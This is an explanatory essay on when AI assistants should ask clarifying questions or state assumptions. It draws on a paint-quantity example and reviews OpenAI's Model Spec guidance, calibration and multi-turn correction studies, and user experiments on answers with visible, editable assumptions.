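With equal groups and ten preferences, an assistant that doesn't ask gets five right on average. If it asks about one, each of the other nine matches the reply with probability (1 − f)² + f², because the two agree when neither has flipped or both have. At f = 0.1 that probability is 0.82, and the expected benefit rises from 5 to 9 × 0.82 = 7.38. At f = 0.4 the probability is 0.52 and the benefit falls to 4.68. One question is worth asking as long as f is below a third, because above that one preference reveals too little about the others.

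When the groups differ in size, maximizing the average benefit can be very bad for the smaller one. Suppose that 90% of users belong to the larger group, there are six preferences, and none of them flips. A single question would reveal all six and leave every user with a benefit of 5. Guessing the majority's preferences gives 90% of users a benefit of 6 and the rest 0, for an average of 5.4. An assistant that maximizes the average would therefore never ask, and would get every preference wrong for 10% of users.

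Park and colleagues also considered objectives that give more weight to the users who do worst. Their main theorem is that in the extreme case, where only the worst outcomes count, each possible number of "yes" replies leads to a different best set of guesses, provided the assistant asks about at most half of the preferences. By contrast, an assistant that maximizes the average uses the replies only to decide which group the user is in.

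For example, suppose the groups are equal, there are 40 preferences and 20 questions, and a user answers yes to 12 of the questions. The assistant should guess yes for all 20 remaining preferences if it wants to maximize the average, but 12 yeses and 8 noes if it wants to protect the worst-off user. The worst-off user is the one for whom every guess is wrong, and this mixture makes such a user as unlikely as possible.

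So the theorem is about how to use replies, not when to ask for them. The researchers found that the best number of questions can rise and then fall as the worst-off users get more weight. If preferences can flip at all, the assistant may still get every guess wrong for some user, whatever strategy it uses, and extra questions then only add to that user's burden.

They also tried the approach on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and treating each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. The average benefit was highest with four questions. When they gave more weight to the worst-off people, nine questions worked best, and with still more weight, all ten did. Asking only one or two questions was worse than asking none, so here too an assistant that judged each question separately might never start asking. Dong and colleagues' rule and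 REVOIR both calculate the benefit of only the next question.

### How reliable are the inputs?

The calculation depends on p, which models estimate poorly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models' confidence in their answers was largely unrelated to whether the answers were correct. Models expressed up to 60% confidence in some of their own wrong answers, but almost none when the same answers came from the user.

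A model's wording isn't much better as a guide. When Sadi and colleagues pooled complete and incomplete questions, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. An unhedged answer was therefore right only about 60% of the time, far below the 98% at which silence becomes the cheapest option. (Some of those errors were plain ignorance, which a question to the user wouldn't have fixed.)

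In the illustration, the user loses more time when the assistant is overconfident than when it is too doubtful. If p is really 0.7 and the assistant believes it is 0.99, it answers without asking and the user loses 6 minutes instead of 2. If it makes the opposite mistake, it asks and the user loses 2 minutes instead of 0.2.

Even when models ask questions, they are not good at asking about what matters. Tang and colleagues paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that didn't, such as the return time of a different vehicle. Before submitting a plan, three of the four models tested learned 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of those that didn't. The fourth hardly asked anything. On one set of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

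Corrections can take longer than expected too. When 19 people answered questions for an AI planner, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan rejected it or gave a hint without supplying the fact needed to fix it. If 43% of corrections need a second exchange, r rises from 3 minutes to about 4.3. Asking is then better when p is below 0.83 instead of 0.82, which hardly changes the comparison. But the participants had a tool that checked each plan, so the study doesn't show how often people notice errors on their own, which matters much more.

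How long a question takes to answer depends on the user and the question. Someone can say how many coats of paint they want in a few seconds, but measuring a room takes several minutes and can't be done from the paint shop. Asking takes the least time up to p = 0.97 if q is half a minute, but only up to p = 0.51 if q is 5 minutes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their model applies the same penalty for a question to every user. Dong and colleagues penalize the tenth question no more than the first, though people probably lose patience. REVOIR lets the user set the penalty, and one test based it on message length, with no penalty up to a word limit.

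The loss from a mistake is usually the hardest input to know. Experimenters can set it by awarding points, but an assistant asked about paint doesn't know whether the user lives next to the shop or an hour away. At p = 0.9, that alone can make any of the three replies the cheapest:

| Loss from an uncorrected error | Silence | Stating | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 0.58 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
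| 60 minutes | 6 | 2.78 | 2 |

An assistant that can't tell these users apart can limit its worst-case loss by stating its assumption. Across the three rows, stating it loses at most 0.78 minutes compared with the best choice, while asking loses up to 1.5 and saying nothing up to 4. But this again assumes that 60% of users notice a wrong assumption. If only 20% do, stating it can lose about 3 minutes, and asking is safer.

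## What do developers' published rules tell assistants to do?

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a rule that resembles this comparison without the numbers. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant should usually attempt the task and tell the user what information would improve the answer, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too ambiguous or difficult to attempt with the information available.

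These rules describe how developers intend assistants to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a target that is usually up to three months ahead of how current models behave.

Before asking, the assistant should try to fill the gap from the conversation or from trusted sources such as files and web pages. For the bedroom, it should look up the coverage if the user has named a paint, and reuse the room's size if it came up earlier. If something is still missing, the assistant can ask, state an assumption, make an informed guess or say what information would help, in any combination. OpenAI warns that trivial questions waste the user's time, and that it may be better to make an assumption the user can correct.

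The rule is a *guideline*, the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority, so context can override it without an explicit instruction. A user who writes "just give me a number" has arguably overridden it. The rule against lying, which covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, ranks higher, and only explicit instructions can override it. An assistant might break this rule if it realises the number of coats matters and doesn't mention it, but not if it never noticed the gap. Applying the rule this way is a stretch, though, because OpenAI's examples of lying involve things like confidential instructions and white lies, not unstated assumptions.

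### When to guess and when to ask

The October 2025 version illustrates the rule with pairs of good and bad replies:

| Request | Approved reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and mentions that the user may have meant another Rochester | Asks whether the user means New York or Minnesota |
| The roster of "the giants" | Asks which of three teams the user means | Lists the San Francisco Giants' players |
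| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Asks about the tone and any special memories | Writes a generic card |
| Python code to translate into JavaScript | Writes code for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, and notes this in a comment | Asks where the code will run |

The first two requests each contain a name that could refer to several things. The difference between them is probably how much likelier one meaning is than the others. Rochester, New York, is the larger city and has the better-known universities, so most people who ask about colleges in Rochester presumably mean that one. "The giants" could just as easily be the baseball team or the American football team. OpenAI does approve of listing the San Francisco players if the assistant remembers that the user is a fan of the team.

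The Giants reply names its team, so a football fan would see the mistake at once. OpenAI still rejects it because the assistant had no basis for the guess. Stating an assumption therefore doesn't excuse a poor one. The reply also lacks the Rochester answer's offer to switch, and it's unclear whether adding one would have made the reply acceptable.

The card request leaves out facts that have no typical values. Only the user knows the couple's memories, and the rejected card has a blank where the husband's name should go. OpenAI explains that a generic card "would not really advance the conversation". This is the least convincing of the four examples. The usual advice is to attempt the task and say what would improve it, and some people would find it easier to react to a rough draft than to describe the tone they want.

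In the code example, the developer had asked for valid JavaScript and nothing else. A question would break that format, and the output might go straight into a program with nobody there to reply. The assistant can state its assumption only in a code comment.

In another example, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The assistant should ask for the name of the medicine rather than guess that it is ibuprofen, because a wrong guess could hurt someone and the user can probably read the label.

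Sometimes the assistant can answer without the missing detail. If a user asks what questions to put to "my nurse", the assistant should not call the nurse "her". Similarly, an assistant estimating paint can give a rate, such as a litre for every 5 square metres of wall for two coats. The rate works for a room of any size, but the user has to do the multiplication.

### Applying the rule to paint

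None of these examples is a numerical estimate, so applying them to paint takes some interpretation. The bedroom question seems closest to the Rochester example, because bedrooms have typical sizes, two coats are common, and a mistake means another trip to the shop. Under the rule, the assistant should give a figure, state what it assumed and say that measurements would improve the estimate.

The question "How long will it take to repay my loan?" is closer to the Valentine's card example if the user gives no amount, interest rate or monthly payment. Any figure would be arbitrary, so the assistant should ask. It should also ask in the paint example if it is about to order tins that the shop won't take back. OpenAI doesn't define when a mistake costs "too much", and careful readers could disagree about cases in between.

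In the Rochester example, the user can tell from the list of colleges if the assistant guessed the wrong state, but someone who gets "about 7 litres" can't tell that it is for two coats. The case for guessing therefore carries over only if the reply includes the assumption.

OpenAI's separate advice on uncertain numbers recommends words such as "about", round numbers and, where appropriate, ranges. In its example, a question about how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable answers but "127" is not. "About 7 litres" follows this advice but doesn't state the number of coats. It may even mislead, because it suggests that the true figure could be 6 or 8, when one coat would take 3.4 litres. A range of 3 to 9 litres covers the possibilities, but the user still won't know how many tins to buy.

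A more useful rule of thumb here, from the same part of the Spec, is that the assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. This is close to the test for whether a parameter is material. Someone buying 5-litre tins for the 4 by 3 metre bedroom needs to know how many coats the assistant assumed, but not whether it included the ceiling.

The Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Taken literally, this discourages guessing, since even a hedged wrong guess ranks below no answer. But an answer that states its assumption, such as "6.7 litres for two coats", is still true when the user wants one coat. It answers a different question from the one the user had in mind, and the user can see that, so it has no obvious place in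 the ranking.

### How the wording changed

The Spec's headings show a gradual shift towards stating assumptions:

| Version | Heading |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" |
| February 2025 | "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" |
| October 2025 | "Consider uncertainty, state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" |

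*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz, quotes the first heading in a list of defaults, and Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* quotes the second in a similar list. The 2024 heading mentions only questions, whereas from 2025 the heading lists stating an assumption first.

In the first draft, reposted as *Large Language Model Spec*, OpenAI planned to give the document to researchers and data labellers who produce training data for RLHF, but it had not yet used that version when it published the draft. If raters do tend to mark down clarifying questions because they see only one reply, they could learn from written guidance when a question deserves a higher rating.

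In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also treats misunderstanding as a safety risk. For example, a user might say "clean up my desktop" and the assistant might delete all the files. To avoid this, OpenAI says the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It reorganises the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A new section covers memory, earlier conversations and other context. According to the German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), that section tells the model to disclose an assumption or ask, and not to decide silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action is costly.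 In OpenAI's example, an agent that automatically pays bills checks with the user if the bank details have changed.

Under this rule, the model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. If someone asks about painting a living room in March and a bedroom in October, an assistant that remembers one coat for the living room shouldn't quietly assume one coat for the bedroom. The rule comes close to prohibiting silent defaults in such cases, but it concerns the use of context and may not apply when the assistant knows nothing about the user.

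Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old. If a request is ambiguous, the model should now cover the possible readings where it can and seek clarification as needed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The bank details example has an obvious answer, since changed details are a familiar sign of fraud and almost anyone would check them. The Rochester and Giants examples are more instructive because similar requests get different treatment.

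Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. This approach leaves more to the model's judgement of each request, so it is harder to say in advance whether Claude should ask about the ceiling.

Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's announcements, lists no further change to the Spec up to 24 November 2026.

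### What the products do

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking, introduced in March 2026, can show a plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it works. This is more like stating an assumption early than asking a question, because the user doesn't have to answer. But the user has to be watching, and the plan has to mention the assumption that matters. For example, a plan to "calculate the wall area and divide by coverage" wouldn't show how many coats of paint the model had assumed.

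ChatGPT Wallet, which lets OpenAI's personal agent buy things, does require a reply from the user. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a Filipino edition of its release notes, says that the user reviews the seller, items, total and payment card before authorising the purchase. This review protects against buying from the wrong shop, but it won't necessarily reveal a mistaken estimate, because someone who sees two tins of paint in the basket may not know that the agent assumed two coats.

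Other product changes may discourage assistants from stating assumptions. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats, and later that month to use fewer phrases such as "If you want…". A stated assumption is a kind of caveat, and the approved Rochester answer ends with a similar offer. The notes don't mention any effect on assumptions, so this is only a possible conflict.

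### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the Spec or accidentally teach the opposite behaviour. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may generalise from it in ways OpenAI did not intend.

Low rates of asking for clarification, such as those Su and Cardie measured, aren't evidence on their own that models break this rule. An answer to the MasterChef Junior question that gave the American date and identified it as American would probably comply, as the Rochester answer does, but one that gave only the date probably would not.

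Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, checked more broadly whether models follow their developers' published rules. They split the documents into separate statements, 46 of them from OpenAI's Spec, and had GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each one. Sixteen models from six developers answered 20 prompts per statement, and other models judged whether each reply complied. The main measure used a developer's own model both to answer and to judge:

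| Developer | Document | Replies judged compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 constitution | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 2025 Model Spec | 75.9% |
| Google | 2022 rules for its Sparrow chatbot | 64% |

The researchers chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad replies, so these figures aren't rates for ordinary use. The figures also don't rank the developers fairly, because each was judged against a different document. The Anthropic and Google documents are several years old, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

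The overall scores barely measure how well a model follows the rules on assumptions and questions. Each rule makes up about 2% of OpenAI's average, so a model could break any one of them in every test and still score nearly 98%.

Automated judges can also apply a rule too literally. One statement in OpenAI's Spec told models to try to prevent imminent harm but to give only generic advice. The judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though those instructions could save a life. A rule to ask "when appropriate" requires even more interpretation. Two judges could disagree about whether asking for the number of coats violates it, because the number may seem obvious to one and not to the other.

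OpenAI now runs its own tests, Model Spec Evals, in which GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply from 1 to 7 using the Spec and a rubric written for that case. The score is the median of five grades. The rubric should reduce disagreements like the one about coats, because it defines the boundary. OpenAI reports broad improvement across successive models, with a small part of it due to judging older models against newer policies. The tests cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples, so they can show whether a model handles a case like Rochester correctly, but not how often it states its assumptions in everyday use.

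## How should an assumption be shown in the answer?

An assistant that decides to state an assumption must also choose where to put it and what form it takes. The table gives the paint estimate in seven forms. Except where a form deliberately varies these details, all seven use a 4 by 3 metre bedroom with walls 2.4 metres high and a paint that covers 10 square metres a litre.

| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
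| Opening sentence | "For two coats on the walls of a 4 by 3 metre room, you need about 7 litres." |
| List at the end | "You need about 7 litres. Assumptions: room 4 by 3 metres, walls 2.4 metres high, door and window ignored, 10 square metres a litre, no spills, two coats, no ceiling." |
| Formula | "2 coats × 33.6 m² of wall ÷ 10 m² a litre = 6.7 litres. Replace any number that is wrong." |
| Table of cases | "One coat: 3.4 litres, or 4.6 with the ceiling. Two coats: 6.7 litres, or 9.1 with the ceiling." |
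| Range | "Between 3 and 9 litres." |
| Editable fields | "Length **4 m**, width **3 m**, coats **2**, ceiling **no**: 6.7 litres." (Each value in bold is a box the user can change.) |
| Answer plus one question | "About 7 litres for two coats on the walls of a 4 by 3 metre room. Is the new colour close to the old one?" |

An assumption in the opening sentence is hard to miss because the user reads it before the number. Someone who wants one coat of paint can correct the assumption in two words, but then has to wait for a new figure. The opening sentence has room for only two or three assumptions, and in this example it leaves out the paint's coverage.

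The list at the end is much more complete, but a user who stops reading at "7 litres" won't see it. The list also puts the number of coats sixth, after the remark about spills, even though applying one coat instead of two would halve the answer.

With the formula, users can correct a value without another reply if they are willing to do the arithmetic. However, the single figure 33.6 doesn't show the room's dimensions. Writing the formula out as 2 × 2 × (4 + 3) × 2.4 ÷ 10 shows them but introduces a second 2, and only one of the 2s is the number of coats, so every number needs a label.

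If a table of cases includes the user's case, the user can pick it without correcting anything. But each added variable multiplies the number of cases. Adding three room sizes and two coverages would turn these four figures into 24. The order of the cases may also mean nothing, since models tend to follow the order of their data.

The range is the quickest to read, but the user still doesn't know how many tins to buy and can't narrow it because the answer leaves out what the range depends on.

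Following the answer with a question gives the user one more sentence to read, and they can use the figure without replying. This approach fails when the question is about the wrong thing. Knowing about the ceiling wouldn't change how many 5-litre tins this user buys, but knowing the colour might, because a colour similar to the existing one may need only one coat.

Editable fields let the user correct a value and see the new total immediately. They work only in an app that can display them, and they cover only the parameters someone thought to include. The idea is older than today's chatbots. *NL4DV* (2020) describes DataTone, a charting system that adds dropdown menus where a request is ambiguous. If someone asks for medals by country, a menu lets them choose gold, silver, bronze or the total.

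Chat assistants now have some of the features needed to let readers adjust an assumption. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* announced that Claude can build graphics inside its replies. The same month, OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* introduced visual explanations of more than 70 concepts, which show how formulas and variables behave in real time. A paint estimate with a slider for the number of coats would be a small extension of these features.

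### Choosing which assumptions to state

Most of these forms have room for only a few assumptions, so the assistant needs a way to choose them. One procedure is to:

1. write down the formula and a default for each parameter;
2. change one parameter at a time to its lowest and highest plausible values;
3. rank the parameters by how much the answer moves;
4. state the ones that could change what the user does.

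For the bedroom, with 5-litre tins, the result is:

| Parameter | Values tried | Litres | Tins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 16 or 8 m² a litre | 4.2 to 8.4 | 1 or 2 |
| Coats | one or two | 3.4 to 6.7 | 1 or 2 |
| Room size | 3 by 3 m or 5 by 4 m | 5.8 to 8.6 | 2 |
| Ceiling | left out or included | 6.7 to 9.1 | 2 |
| Door and window | 3 m² subtracted or ignored | 6.1 to 6.7 | 2 |

Only the coverage and the number of coats can each change the purchase on their own. A good answer might therefore be: "For two coats on the walls of a 4 by 3 metre room, you need two 5-litre tins. One is enough if you only want one coat, or if the label lists coverage of at least 14 square metres per litre." The answer includes the room size because the figure of 14 depends on it.

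The quality of the ranking depends on the values the assistant tries. If it had tried only coverages of 10 and 12 square metres a litre, the number of tins would not have changed, and the assistant would have left coverage out of the answer.

Changing one parameter at a time also misses combinations, such as the larger room with its ceiling painted, which takes a third tin. A program can instantly check all 32 combinations of the values in the table, and the answer needn't show them.

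Where an assumption appears in the answer should depend on how likely it is to be wrong as well as how much it affects the result. Walls 4 metres high would raise the estimate to 11.2 litres and three tins, but few bedrooms have them, so the first sentence doesn't need to mention the height. *BlindToChange* (2026) similarly proposes that AI agents whose knowledge may be out of date weigh how likely an assumption is to be outdated against how much the answer depends on it. It also points out that an agent first has to list what it has implicitly assumed, because answers rarely mention the facts that matter. The paint formula makes that list easy to write, but "How big an emergency fund do I need?" has no standard formula, so an assistant could rank the assumptions on its list perfectly and still omit the important one.

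*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests a stricter rule, under which the assistant identifies every missing detail whose effect on the answer exceeds a threshold and asks about the most important ones before answering. In the bedroom example, the assistant would give no figure until the user had settled the number of coats. That seems too strict when a mistake only means a second trip to the shop, but the assistant could use the same threshold to decide which assumptions to state.

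### Ranges from missing facts and ranges from the world

A wide range is more likely to contain the true value but tells the user less. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster found that people often prefer a narrow range that just misses the true value to a very wide one that contains it. A user may therefore prefer "about 7 litres" to "3 to 9", even if the 7 rests on a guess about the coats.

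When part of a range comes from a fact the user can supply, the assistant can give a separate range for each plausible value of that fact. Suppose someone asks what £10,000 in savings will grow to and doesn't say for how long. If the plausible periods are ten and twenty years, and the plausible returns are 3% and 7% a year, the full range is £13,000 to £39,000. That range mixes uncertainty about the period, which the user knows, with uncertainty about the return, which nobody knows. The assistant can separate them by answering "£13,000 to £20,000 after ten years, or £18,000 to £39,000 after twenty". The user can then pick the range for their period, which reflects only the uncertainty about the return.

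The same split works for paint. "Three to nine litres" becomes "3 to 4 litres for one coat on the walls, or 6 to 8 for two". Each of the narrower ranges still allows for spills and absorbent plaster.

The assistant has to judge how wide the range should be for the part that comes from the world, and models have been mediocre at this. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 178 statistics drawn from data on health, salaries and company funding. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. The researchers combined such conditions at random, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Each model had to give a probability distribution instead of a single number.

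OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than an estimate based on five random records from the relevant group for 37% of the salary statistics, 51% of the funding statistics and 74% of the health statistics. So for salaries and funding, estimates from the model's general knowledge were about as accurate as those from five records, or less accurate.

The widths of the models' ranges were also unreliable. For company funding, even with the best models, it took three standard deviations on either side of the central estimate to capture 80% of the true values. In a well-calibrated normal distribution, about 1.3 standard deviations is enough, so the ranges were less than half as wide as they should have been. For salaries, the models were underconfident. They tended to overestimate in all three fields. Their uncertainty was a good guide to error for the health statistics but not consistently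 for the other two fields. Changing the prompt or the reasoning effort made little difference.

The models in the study date from April 2025 or earlier, and current models may well do better. The study's questions left nothing out, so it covers only uncertainty about the world. When a fact about the user is missing, the assistant can calculate the range by putting different values into the formula instead of relying on its own confidence, though this works only if the values are plausible.

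### What happens when people can see the assumptions

Stating an assumption helps only if the user reads it. The most relevant experiment is on data analysis. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) made a model's assumptions visible and editable.

The researchers first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Of the 301 prompts, 36 corrected an assumption the model had made. They then built two tools. One worked step by step and showed a few editable assumptions beside each piece of code. The other showed all its assumptions about the data first, then a plan, then the code. Eighteen people experienced in Python did two tasks with each tool and two with an ordinary chat version. The researchers chose tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. One asked for the top products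 by Nivea, and the AI overlooked the brand's sub-brands.

| | Ordinary chat | Step by step | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times participants declared a task finished with an error still in it (36 tasks per tool) | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Tasks never completed | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Easier to check than chat, according to participants | – | Yes | Yes |
| More overwhelming than chat, according to participants | – | No significant difference reported | Yes |

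People felt more in control with the editable assumptions and found mistakes easier to fix. They also missed fewer errors, eight against 13, but the differences in missed errors and in time were small enough to be chance. With 18 participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It does show that people can feel able to check an answer and still not catch what is wrong with it. Across all three tools, participants overlooked an error 31 times in 108 tasks, even though the researchers had told them to look for mistakes, a warning that someone buying paint would not have had.

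Participants who used the all-at-once tool found some of its assumptions irrelevant, and the long list at the end of the paint answer has the same problem. Many also wanted to see a result before they looked at any assumptions. One participant said they would "just go with it" if the assumptions were fixed, but that being able to edit the assumptions made them more critical. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest attempting the whole task first and then giving the user plenty of places to intervene. For an estimate, that means showing the figure with its main assumption and keeping the other values one click away.

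*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) had a more positive result with database queries. It tested STEPS, a tool that turns a generated query into plain-language steps that the user can edit. Participants using STEPS completed 6.7 tasks on average and got 5.7 right, more than with either of two earlier tools. People who knew the query language did no better than people who didn't. That is encouraging for household estimates, where most users couldn't check a calculation written as code but could read "multiply by two coats". But the earlier tools also let users intervene, so the result is evidence about how to show the steps, not whether to show them.

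People also seem to like fixing small errors by hand. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) describes users of a map-making tool that accepted both typed requests and direct edits. When the model got a request partly right, participants quickly switched to editing the map themselves instead of explaining again. A box for the number of coats likewise lets people correct the number without typing another request.

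None of these studies measured how often people notice a wrong assumption in an otherwise convincing answer. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) names this as the main question it leaves open, and proposes planting errors in the model's queries and counting how many users catch them. A similar test for estimates would be inexpensive. Participants would first learn that their room needs only one coat of paint. Half would then see "about 7 litres for two coats", while the other half would see the number of coats in a list at the end of the answer.

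### Whether the model takes the correction

When a user corrects a wrong assumption, the correction helps only if the assistant uses it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models handle information much worse when it arrives in pieces. They split complete tasks so that a simulated user revealed one fact per message. In one task, the user asks how much profit a friend made on a house, and only later mentions the purchase price, the repairs and the rise in value.

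Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when models received the information in pieces over a conversation than when they received it all at once. In school mathematics, the task closest to an everyday estimate, the average score fell from 87% to 60%. Putting all the reworded pieces into one message preserved about 95% of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The scoring was generous, since a model got credit for its best answer at any point in the conversation.

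Laban and colleagues trace part of the loss to early assumptions. Models often answered before they had the facts, filled the gaps themselves, and then built on those answers after the user had supplied the real values. In code and mathematics, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first answer came in the first fifth of the exchange and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This comparison is observational, so the problems that models answered early may have differed in other ways. But the answers also grew longer with each attempt, which is consistent with models keeping material from earlier attempts.

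Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do somewhat better. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in September 2026 and found a loss of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. The best recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, therefore lost about 29% less than GPT-4o. These point losses aren't comparable with the 39%, which is a relative drop. The newer test also seems to have been easier for every model, since GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original study.

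Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss in scores came from the model's own earlier replies. They replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the average loss. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change corrected 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. A model's earlier assumptions can mislead it, but they don't explain most of the loss, and sometimes they help.

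In both studies the user mainly added facts, which is different from objecting to a stated assumption. Lin and colleagues looked at explicit corrections, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks. In their opening example, an assistant polishes a memo for a board meeting, learns that it is for engineers investigating a failure, and adds the causes but keeps the boardroom tone. They call such leftovers *contamination*, and compared four ways of replying to an unclear request:

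| Reply | Committed to a wrong reading | Contamination score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Ask first, then start again from the clarified request | 0% | 0 |

In a small test judged by a Gemini model, listing assumptions helped, but less than asking. Contamination was about twice as bad in code as in writing, presumably because an early assumption gets built into the code's structure. A paint estimate has little structure, so recalculating it for one coat should be easy. A retirement plan is more like code, because thirty yearly figures depend on one assumed return.

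The best models probably seldom miss a correction entirely. In an example from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user changes their preferred way of learning from "visual" to "reading" and later says that "visual" is out of date. When asked for the current preference, a small 2024 model answered "visual", while GPT-4o got it right. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that even models with access to documents did worse on average when questions arrived in pieces, whichever retrieval method they used.

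Training can help a great deal, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught models to wait until they had the facts, then trained each one to answer a mathematics problem spread over several messages as it would if the whole problem came in a single message. The models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. They did so partly by not answering early, so the result doesn't show that a model can give a provisional estimate and then revise it cleanly.

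Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask, raised its score by only about one point in Laban and colleagues' test. Repeating all the earlier facts with each new message raised it more, from 59 to 65, but that was still far below the 93 it scored on complete requests. Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation and put everything in one message. For the paint question, that means typing "one coat, walls only, 4 by 3 metres" into a new chat, which is easy only if the first answer named those values.

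Lin and colleagues got better results with an instruction to discard earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. It removed all the contamination they measured and raised the success rate from 17.5% to 27.5%. An assistant can likewise recalculate an estimate with the whole formula instead of adjusting the old total.

Editable fields avoid the problem if ordinary code does the calculation, because changing two coats to one then always halves the litres. The fields in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' tools instead passed the edited assumption back to a language model, which sometimes seemed to ignore it. If the interface has only text, the assistant can repeat the corrected value in the new answer: "For one coat on the walls of a 4 by 3 metre room, about 3.4 litres." If the new answer still says two coats, the user can see that the correction failed.

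## What happens to users when the assistant asks first?

An assistant that asks before it answers has fewer wrong assumptions to correct, and people tend to like being asked. In one recent experiment, though, people who had answered the assistant's questions spent less time checking its answer and accepted more of its mistakes.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment or planning a night in New York. Half got an answer straight away, and the other half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement stated in the request.

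In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asks whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone do it. Users who choose to install it themselves get a plan for doing so, but in the faulty version the lock takes two weeks to arrive, which misses the original deadline. Anyone could catch the mistake by comparing the answer with the request, which stayed on the screen.

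| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the mistake when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |

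The difference in the last row could be due to chance. The others are statistically significant, though several only narrowly. The effects were small to medium, at about 0.5 standard deviations for reading time and 0.4 for acceptance overall. The reading times don't include the time people spent answering the questions.

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more likely to accept its answers, whether correct or faulty, but they were no worse at telling the two apart. They accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones by 24 percentage points, compared with 22 points when the assistant asked no questions. The harm depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If 10 answers in 100 contained a mistake and people accepted answers at the rates in the table, asking would raise the number of faulty answers accepted from about 4 to 5 and the number of correct ones from 55 to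 68.

Some of the extra acceptance also came from answers that fit people's preferences better. When the assistant didn't ask, the researchers picked each preference at random. Each decision involved three preferences with two options each, so an answer given without questions matched all three only one time in eight on average, compared with one in two after two questions. People who weren't asked therefore requested more changes because of a preference, for 19% of answers compared with 11% in the other group. A real assistant would usually assume the most common preference, which works better than choosing at random, so the study probably overstates how much more satisfying it is to be asked.

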